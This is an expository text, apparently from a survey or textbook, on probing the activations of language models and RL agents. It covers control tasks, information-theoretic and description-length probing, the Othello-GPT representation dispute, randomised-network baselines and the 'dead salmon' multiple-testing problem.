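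Most large probes were far larger than necessary. When Hewitt and Liang cut the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences also helped in some cases. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. It lowered the two-layer probe's part-of-speech selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

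Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word the network is processing. Since many words nearly always have the same part of speech, a probe can often predict the part of speech from the word alone, so the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may have little to do with grammar.

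Low selectivity shows that the probe could have achieved a good score by memorising, but it may still have found a real pattern in the activations.

To build a control task for an agent, one must first decide what should receive the random labels in place of words. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. The natural choice is whatever the probe might recognise and memorise. In a maze, one could give each cell a random label and keep it for every visit. If a probe for "the exit is within five steps" does no better than a probe for those random labels, it may have learned to recognise each cell and memorised its answer. Testing the probe on new mazes, where the memorised answers are useless, would show whether it had.

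### Controls for position in a sequence

Elapsed time can stand in for many target variables, so it needs its own control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapted control tasks to this problem. They had two language models reason in writing about 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the activations from one token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted that outcome from the copied activations alone, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

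Copying tends to work better from early tokens than from late ones, so a probe could score well just by distinguishing early tokens from late ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to guard against this. The origin control assigns the same random label to all activations at a given position, such as the 40th token of every answer. The within-position control shuffles the real labels at each position among the questions. This preserves the exact success rate at each position but randomizes which questions succeed.

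Suppose a navigating agent holds the key in one of four episodes at step 5 and in three of them at step 50. A predictor that knows only the step number ranks every moment at step 50 above every moment at step 5. The 4 moments with the key and 4 without form 16 pairs. The predictor ranks 9 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and the other 6 are ties, which count half, so its AUROC is (9 + 3) / 16 = 0.75. Shuffling the labels among the episodes at each step changes none of these counts, so the AUROC stays at 0.75 and the selectivity is zero. A probe that detects whether the agent holds the key scores 1 on the true labels, but on shuffled labels only the step number helps it predict.

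In the actual study, the probes trained on labels shuffled within positions reached only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so position alone had little predictive value. Average selectivity against this control was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, compared with 0.221 and 0.197 against the origin control. All 50 probes, one for each task and model, scored higher than the within-position control, though one did so by only 0.042.

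The shuffle also does not rule out that the probe detects only how easy a question is. Shuffling separates the labels from their questions as well as from their activations, so such a probe would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, and would appear selective. Computing the AUROC separately within each question would test for this, just as scoring within tasks does for predictions of an agent's failure.

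### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of holding the probe back. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the activations *R* and the target variable *T*, which is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*:

*H*(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

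*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the target before seeing the activations, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the remainder directly, because that would take the true probabilities. But a probe's expected loss on new data, the cross-entropy, can never be below it:

loss = *H*(*T* | *R*) + KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so *I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − loss. If an agent takes each of three corridors equally often, *H*(*T*) = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A linear probe with a loss of 0.9 bits then shows that the activations hold at least 0.68 bits about the corridor, and a nonlinear probe with a loss of 0.4 bits shows that they hold at least 1.18. Both bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the real amount, so on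 this view one should always use the best probe available.

According to the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about a variable: *I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) for any function *c*. Later layers therefore hold no more information about the target than the input does, but they need not hold less. If every input produces different activations, which is almost certain when the activations are long lists of real numbers, one could in principle recover the input from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the activations of BERT, a widely used language network, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language rather than of BERT.

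Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solver of Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is memory. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the probe with a hidden layer often mislabelled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and took this as a sign that the probe was combining clues on its own. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

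They then measured how much more information a multilingual BERT holds than fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. On parts of speech, BERT held more information than fastText in only five of eleven languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish it was behind by 4.2%. In theory BERT cannot hold less than fastText, since its activations determine which word it is reading, so the Turkish result must come from imperfect probes. Even a deliberately strong probe can fall well short of the ideal one that the argument assumes.

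Pimentel and colleagues grant that BERT may make information easier to extract. They recommend that researchers define and measure this ease of extraction, but they did not attempt it themselves.

The claim that nothing is lost needs more caution for agents with a memory. Rounding can discard information, and an agent that overwrites a fixed-size memory at every step can permanently lose early observations. A strong probe is the right tool for testing whether the information survives at all in such agents. In Allchin's automaton agents, a nonlinear probe failed on almost the same automata as the linear one, which suggests that the state was missing from those agents' activations rather than just encoded in a form the linear probe couldn't read.

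### What a given kind of probe can use

Pimentel and colleagues called it a false choice to ask whether the activations encode a variable or the probe has learned the task. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, answered with the same mathematics. Rearranging the formulas above gives

loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL

*H*(*T*) is the same for every probe and every layer. A low loss can therefore come from activations that contain a lot of information or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely, and the loss alone is not enough to determine which.

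Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks are nearly equivalent to the comparison Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which randomises the activations or removes information from them but leaves the labels unchanged. In theory the two approaches have almost the same error, but the experimental support is weaker than they suggest. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as high agreement because the correlation was no better (0.06 to 0.18) between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion. One could equally conclude that all these measures are noisy guides to choosing a probe.

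*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) supplies the missing definition of ease of extraction. Its starting point is an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to someone who cannot break the code. The remedy is to fix a family of predictors *V* in advance, for instance all linear probes, and to count only the information that this family can use:

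*I*ᵥ(*R* → *T*) = *H*ᵥ(*T* | nothing) − *H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*)

*H*ᵥ(*T* | *R*) is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach from the activations, and *H*ᵥ(*T* | nothing) is the lowest it can reach without them. In the lever example, a linear probe's loss is 1 bit with or without the activations, so the linearly usable information about the door is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A probe with two hidden units can reach a loss of 0 from the activations, so the information usable by such probes is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the agent's next layer has an activation that is 1 when the door is open, the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit in that layer, while the mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such a rise does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information more usable without creating any.

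Much of the disagreement disappears once a claim specifies the probe family. If a researcher wants to show that an agent has lost some information, the family should be as powerful as possible, because a weak probe's failure is little evidence of loss. If the claim is that the agent has already worked something out, a linear family is a sensible choice, though not the only one, because each unit in a network's next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the current one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold much information in total but little that a restricted family can use.

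A fixed family of probes may also suit one network better than another. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, argue that each set of activations should be judged by whichever classifier suits it best. Since nobody can try every classifier, they examine the geometry directly, merging neighbouring examples with the same label into groups for as long as no group overlaps one with a different label. If the number of groups equals the number of labels, a linear probe can fit the training data perfectly. For 17 parts of speech, the method found 17 groups in four of five language networks and 1,487 in the fifth, RoBERTa-large. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so the count seems to be very sensitive to a few stray points. It also describes only the training data.

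Belinkov describes a more practical proposal, which is to train probes of various sizes and report their accuracy against their complexity. High accuracy from the simplest probe means something different from accuracy that rises only when the probe becomes large.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in one number. Suppose Alice has an agent's activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability *p*, a good code needs −log₂ *p* bits to send it, so more accurate probes allow shorter messages. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice needs extra bits to tell him about it.

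The online code gets round this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive. They agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training method, and they divide the *n* examples into blocks that end at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*_S = *n*. Alice sends the first block without any probe, at log₂ *K* bits per label for *K* possible labels. Both then train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, train again on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

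*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | activations in block *i* + 1)

where the sum runs over *i* = 1 to *S* − 1 and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* examples. The table gives made-up figures for 800 moments in which an agent is in one of four rooms, so that a label costs 2 bits without a probe. The control labels are random but fixed for each place in the world.

| Moments sent | Probe trained on | Real labels: bits each | Bits in block | Control labels: bits each | Bits in block |
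|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.4 | 280 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.6 | 240 |
| Total | | | 500 | | 910 |

Without a probe, the message would take 1,600 bits. The real labels compress by a factor of 1,600 / 500 = 3.2 and the control labels by a factor of 1.8. Suppose that both probes, once trained on all 800 moments, fit their labels equally well and could each encode them in 160 bits. Their final accuracy might then be identical, but finding the rule for the rooms took 340 additional bits and memorising the random labels took 750. Voita and Titov treat these additional bits as the amount needed to describe the probe.

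The other method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and adds them to the bits needed for the labels. A weight needs fewer bits if its exact value matters little. Training minimises the total, which removes units the probe doesn't need.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, using the two-layer probe with 1,000 units per layer that had shown little selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, which encodes each word without using the rest of the sentence.

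| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Online code: real (thousand bits) | Online code: control (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took nearly twice as many bits to describe. The pattern was the same with the variational code, where training cut the probe's hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real labels and to 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also ranked layers 1 and 2 more consistently than accuracy did, since their order by accuracy changed with the random starting weights.

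With this method, researchers largely avoid having to find the one probe size or training-set size at which results for real and random labels differ. The method also stays within the information-theoretic limit, because the expected saving over a code based on label frequencies alone cannot exceed the mutual information.

Description length also depends on the kind of probe, the training method, the block boundaries and, for the variational code, what counts as a simple set of weights. Lengths are therefore comparable only within one set-up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses description-length probing, describes a version that updates the probe after every label instead of after every block.

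*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) shows that the ranking of two representations can also flip as the dataset grows. In its example, the label is the parity of certain bits in a string of *d* bits. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string. Suppose the copy is wrong 10% of the time and *d* is 100. Encoding the labels from the copy takes about 0.47 bits per label, however many examples there are. Encoding them from the raw string takes 1 bit per label until there are enough examples to solve for the rule, about 100, and nothing after that. With 200 examples, the copy gives the shorter code, at 94 bits against about 100. With 1,000 examples, the raw string does, at about 100 bits against 470. This flip requires a probe that can solve for a parity rule. A linear probe cannot, so with one the noisy copy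 would give the shorter code at any dataset size.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known dispute over probe power concerns a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's only input is a list of squares, such as "C5, D6", with no rules or picture of the board. It learns to continue the list with a legal move, whether or not that move helps to win the game. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

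The network presumably keeps track of the board, since it chooses legal moves so reliably. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they reached on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but were still wrong at least 25% of the time on the untrained copy, so the hidden layer was clearly not working out the board by itself from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but that the representation is nonlinear "in an essential way".

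They also tested whether the network uses this representation. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to black:

*x* ← *x* − α × (gradient of the probe's loss with respect to *x*)

Here *x* is the activations, α is the step size, and the loss compares the probe's output with the altered board. They applied this update at several successive layers and then let the network choose a move. For an altered board with ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones it missed, so each wrong move counts twice. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

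*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but changed the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With the new labels, a linear probe had an error rate as low as 0.4%.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Lowest error on the trained network |
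|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The reason is another form of the lever problem. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. A linear probe cannot combine ownership and turn in this way, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The nonlinear probe in the first study was probably computing just this combination. The 25% error also fits this explanation. On average about half the squares are empty, so a linear probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

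Li and colleagues split their data at random by position rather than by game, which can inflate a probe's score. But the probe of the untrained copy used the same split and still had a high error, and Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 separate games.

Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler intervention. Each label has its own direction, the list of weights that the linear probe uses for it. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the intervention. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors against 2.73. The older method gave 0.12 and 0.11 errors on the same two tests. The two methods worked about equally well for changing a disc's colour, so the first study's intervention alone would have given a researcher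 no reason to doubt that the representation was nonlinear. An intervention can confirm that a representation affects the model's output without showing that the probe describes it in the simplest way.

Later studies support the result obtained with the new labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes using these labels were 90.8% accurate at the first layer and 99.5% at the last. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

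### The labels as part of the hypothesis

The claim that the same network represents the board linearly was false with one set of labels and true with another. A probing result therefore always applies to a particular combination of variable, labelling and kind of probe. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a network that predicts gravity has an activation equal to the square of the distance between two bodies. One can call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Because the law of gravity uses the square, the second description may be more natural.

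Agents that move around raise the same problem constantly. Suppose an agent's activations record that the goal is *f* metres ahead and *l* metres to the left, and also the sine and cosine of its heading θ, measured anticlockwise from east. The goal's distance to the east is

east = *f* cos θ − *l* sin θ

A linear probe can decode *f* and *l*, but it cannot form the products, so it fails to recover the goal's map coordinates. A researcher who probed only for map coordinates might conclude that the agent doesn't represent the goal's location, even though the agent could walk straight to it.

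When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, it is worth checking whether the hidden layer may be combining the probed variable with a second one. One can hold the second variable fixed by fitting a separate linear probe for each of its values. In Othello, one probe would cover positions with Black to move and another those with White to move. Within each group, "black" and "mine" are either always the same or always opposite, so both probes should read the colours well even with the original labels. For the navigating agent, one would fit a probe for each heading.

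Relabelling risks moving computation from the probe into the labels. Converting "mine" back to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is. That is trivial in Othello, and Nanda and colleagues found independent evidence that the network itself uses the new labels, since parts of it attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. With a more elaborate relabelling, the researcher may be doing the computation that the probe was supposed to detect. If researchers try dozens of labellings, one may also fit by chance, so they should retest the best one on episodes they didn't use to choose it.

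## Baselines that show what training added

Suppose an agent's observations never show whether it is carrying a key, but a probe can predict this from the agent's memory with 92% accuracy. How much of that accuracy comes from training depends on how accurate a prediction could be without the trained agent. The table gives made-up scores for the usual comparisons.

| Comparison | Accuracy | What a clearly higher score for the agent rules out |
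|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 70% | The probe only gives the frequent answer |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 69% | The probe only fits chance patterns |
| Current observation | 74% | The answer is visible at that moment |
| Step number | 80% | The probe only detects how long the episode has run |
| All observations so far | 85% | A weighted sum of past observations gives the answer |
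| Same network before training | 87% | The network's design and random weights are enough |
| Network trained directly on the target | 99% | Nothing, since this is an upper bound |

The probe on the trained agent scores 22 points higher than always guessing the most common label, but only 5 points higher than a probe on an untrained copy of the agent. Every comparison should use the same test episodes and labels, and every probe should get the same tuning. The untrained copy should process the observations that the trained agent recorded, so that both scores come from the same data.

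### Shuffled labels

This baseline involves assigning the labels to moments at random, training a new probe, and repeating this many times. The spread of the scores shows how well a probe can do by chance. Retraining the probe each time can reduce false alarms. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested ways of detecting from activations whether a language model has memorised a benchmark. A test that kept the fitted probe and only resampled the items gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for one that retrained the probe on each shuffle.

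For agents, it also matters whether labels are shuffled by step or by episode. When whole episodes swap label sequences, neighbouring steps still share labels, so a leak between training and test data shows up as a suspiciously good score on the wrong labels. Shuffling individual steps hides the leak, because neighbouring steps no longer share a label and a probe gains nothing by recognising the episode.

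If a probe scores higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, that shows only that the labels are somehow related to the activations, perhaps through the step number or something visible on the screen. The control tasks described earlier are a stricter test.

### The current observation and the full history

The raw-observation baseline is a probe of the same kind, fitted to the agent's observations instead of its activations. It suits games where the current observation shows everything that matters, such as Sokoban, which a later section examines. It is too weak for an agent with memory. In the key example, the agent picked up the key at an earlier step, so a probe on a memory that holds any trace of that step will outperform a probe on the current observation. Beating this baseline therefore shows only that the memory holds some information about the past.

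Wijmans and colleagues, for example, trained a probe to detect collisions from the internal representations of blind navigation agents. The agents receive their coordinates and heading at every step, and a blocked move should leave both almost unchanged. Detecting a collision therefore takes more than one observation, but two consecutive observations are nearly enough. The probe's success requires the agent to remember one step, and provides little evidence about longer memory.

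A fairer baseline gives the probe all the observations so far, or as many recent ones as the variable could depend on. If a linear probe does as well on these observations as on the agent's memory, the agent may simply have stored them. Some variables are easy to compute but can't be read from the observations by a linear probe, such as whether the count of 1s is even or odd in the parity task of *When Does Reward Teach State?*. Under random play, the current symbol doesn't predict parity, and a weighted sum of the whole sequence does little better, because each 1 reverses the effect of all the others. Allchin also trained a network that saw only a fixed window of recent symbols, and it scored at chance on sequences much longer than its training episodes. If a linear probe can read parity from an agent's memory, the agent must therefore have processed its history, whereas it may only have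 stored its observations if the probe reads "key picked up".

### What random weights already compute

A linear probe on raw input has another weakness as a baseline. A linear probe on activations is applied after nonlinear layers, which transform the input even before training, so a difference in accuracy between the two probes may not come from training.

In a grid version of the collision example, the input is the change in the agent's position since the last step, (*x*, *y*), which is (0, 0) after a collision. A linear probe cannot pick out collisions from this input, because (0, 0) is the average of the four possible moves, so the probe's score for a collision is always the average of its scores for those moves. The same input could instead pass through three units with arbitrary weights before reaching the probe.

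| Last step | (*x*, *y*) | max(0, 0.8*x* + 0.3*y*) | max(0, −0.6*x* + 0.7*y*) | max(0, −0.2*x* − 0.9*y*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| West | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| North | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| South | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Collision | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe that adds up the three units and predicts "collision" when the sum is below 0.4 is right every time. Some draws of three random units would miss one of the directions, but with a few dozen units almost every draw works. A researcher who compared the agent only with its raw input would see a linear probe fail on the raw input and succeed on the agent's activations, and might attribute the difference to training.

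According to the theory of random features, a linear probe on enough random nonlinear units can predict almost any smooth function of the input as closely as one likes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how many units this takes. They turned two hidden numbers into 256 cosine waves, fed these to a small network, and fitted linear probes to recover the two numbers. From a width of about 100 units, the probe reached an *R*² close to 1 whether or not they had trained the network. The simulation shows that a near-perfect score need not come from training, but it is weak evidence of how much a random network adds to raw input, because the two numbers are probably easy to decode from the 256 waves as well.

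Training had changed something else. Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction backwards, from the two numbers to the activations:

reverse *R*² = 1 − (variance of the activations that the variable leaves unexplained) / (total variance of the activations)

The reverse score measures how much of a network's activity the two numbers account for. With 1,024 units, it was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for the trained one, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. The two numbers could therefore be read from the random network's activity even though they accounted for little of it. The reverse score needs careful interpretation for an agent, because an agent that tracks twenty things at once may devote a small share of its activity to each.

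### The same network before training

The untrained copy has the same design as the agent and gets the same input, so it accounts for everything in the two previous subsections except what the agent learned. Comparing the agent with this copy can overturn a probing result. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed SynFlowNet, an agent that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and earns reward for drug-likeness, a standard score computed from a molecule's properties. Linear probes could read size, polarity and other chemical properties from its 256 activations, but a network of the same design with random weights did essentially as well on every property. It came within 0.005 even on drug-likeness, which the agent was trained to increase. The network's input lists the atoms and bonds, and pooling over the atoms gives a rough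 summary of the molecule even without training.

Larger networks may be especially prone to representing concepts before any training. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) describes agents that play chess on small boards. The untrained agent for the 6 × 6 board could already represent some concepts, probably because it was bigger and had residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

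A baseline needs more than one untrained copy of the network, because each copy's weights are a random draw. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tests networks that analyse brain-wave recordings, and reports that probe scores on two random draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115 (0.857 against 0.741). On one task, five of six trained networks beat their untrained copies by 0.032 to 0.065, not much more than the typical difference between two untrained copies. On sleep staging, three of the six untrained networks did at least as well as the trained ones. An agent's untrained copy can also match or beat it for a good reason, since training on reward doesn't favour keeping information that the agent's actions don't need.

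### A network trained on the answer

A network of the same design trained directly on the target serves as the upper baseline, showing how high a score the design and data allow.

The upper bound must come from the same kind of data as the agent's score. On Allchin's mod 3 task, the best agents' probe gap was 0.34, a little over half of the 0.60 that directly trained networks reached. But the 0.60 was measured on random play, where a probe has more room to improve on guessing the most common label than it does on a skilled agent's own play. Allchin also trained agents to predict the true state as well as earn reward, and their gap on mod 3 was 0.36. The ordinary agents reached nearly all of that bound. On a counter with eleven states, they reached only 31% of the equivalent bound, so the shortfall on that task is real.

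### The dead salmon

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a difference between photographs and rest. At a threshold of *p* < 0.001, then a common choice, they found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spine. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold by chance. No voxel passed after they corrected for the number of tests.

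*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment on BERT, a language network, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over the words, and looked for signs of whether the review was positive. Some of the main directions in which the activations varied correlated with this at *p* < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted it better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing about films or language. This is likely because even random weights turn each word into its own repeatable pattern. The average therefore retains some information about which words occur, and words like "awful" help indicate whether a review is positive.

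Correcting for the number of tests takes care of this example, as it did for the salmon. The paper is more concerned with cases where a probe clearly beats chance and would still do so after any correction, but doesn't beat a randomised network. Its remedy is a test. One randomises the network *B* times, runs the whole analysis on each copy, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

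Suppose a probe on a trained agent scores 0.81, and one of 20 randomised copies scores 0.82 while the rest score less. Then *p* = 2/21 = 0.095, which is not significant at the 5% level. The smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised copies in each.

The researchers probed the trained BERT for sentiment using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on the randomised copies, although the later layers showed a rising trend. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A probe with 768 weights, one for each activation in a layer, may fit too poorly on about 900 training sentences to reveal a difference.

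In the second task, probes predicted parts of speech for 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. The paper points out that the other layers also contain the information. Much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so what matters is how much the trained network adds.

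The third task repeats a well-known experiment in which probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. The model was Pythia-160M, and the randomised copies kept its trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an *R*² of about 0.45. *R*² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of the randomised copies, but stayed level or rose slightly across the trained layers. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised copies. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, but the standard deviation measures how much the copies differ from one another, and the gain in *R*² was modest. Most of the geographic information the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

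Testing against networks with fully random weights limits false positives to a chosen rate. At the 5% level, up to one random network in twenty will still pass, and more will if a researcher tests every layer and reports the best. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon result can remain after this comparison is therefore too strong.

A baseline can also randomise only part of the network. Keeping the trained embeddings, as with Pythia, isolates what the later layers add, and randomising a single block isolates what that block adds. A partly trained checkpoint shows what the rest of training contributed. The paper also lists random rotations, which mix all of a layer's activations while preserving the distances between activation vectors. These suit claims about individual activations but are of little use for a linear probe, which can undo the rotation and score the same.

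### What a randomised network cannot settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. The first is estimation error, which includes results that change with the random seed, data or settings, and failure to correct for multiple tests. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when researchers use a linear probe to read black and white discs from Othello-GPT. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when someone presents decodability as proof that the network computes a variable. The random BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between measurement and claim.

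Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and randomised networks expose many of the mismatches. Neither helps with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. In its example, two units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, so "the first unit does it", "the second does it" and "both do it" all predict the output perfectly. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by setting the units one at a time to values that differ from the input.

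If an agent opens the door as soon as it has the key in every recorded episode, "has the key" and "the door is open" have almost the same labels. A probe trained to predict one will also predict the other, and every baseline in the opening table leads to the same conclusion about both. The researcher needs episodes in which the labels differ, such as ones where the door is open from the start.

The untrained copy also doesn't show which variables matter to the agent. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson compared probe scores for six chess concepts with each concept's importance for playing strength. Subtracting the untrained network's score did not improve the correlation, which went from 0.69 to 0.64 for a linear probe. With six concepts, that change is too small to mean much, but an improvement should not be expected, because the subtraction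 estimates what training added to the encoding, and a network can depend heavily on information that was available before training. For example, whether one side has a queen is one of the most important facts about a position, but it is easy to work out from the pieces on the board, which any chess network receives as input. A probe may therefore score well on the untrained copy, leaving little for training to add.

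### Cheap signals as the real competitor

A probe trained to tell two sets of examples apart will use any difference between them. Braun describes this problem in research on whether a language model saw a given text in training. In several popular test sets, the seen texts date from before a certain day and the unseen ones from after it. Classifiers with no access to the model score well on these sets because topics and style change over time. Researchers should therefore compare a probe with the best predictor they can build from surface features alone.

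Subtracting such a baseline adds noise. When Braun re-estimated the surface baseline on different random splits, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the scores did under shuffled labels. Accounting for this variation raised the *p*-value of the study's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

For a language-model agent, the obvious surface facts are the length of its text, the number of turns, the last tool it used and the words themselves. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared all of these with activations in the study of memory needs cited earlier. As an agent's history grows, at some point it should compress the older part, and later it may need to recall evidence it removed. A language model labeled where each need arose among 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs on 600 questions. The researchers kept all runs on the same question on one side of the data split. The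 figures are AUROCs.

| Predictor | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Text length and turn number | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Length, turn number and last tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word frequencies in recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Embedding of recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.831 | 0.765 |

The recall probe is stronger than the compression probe when both are compared with surface predictors. Length and turn number alone account for most of the compression probe's score, whereas no surface predictor does well on recall. The compression probe looks better when both are compared with guessing.

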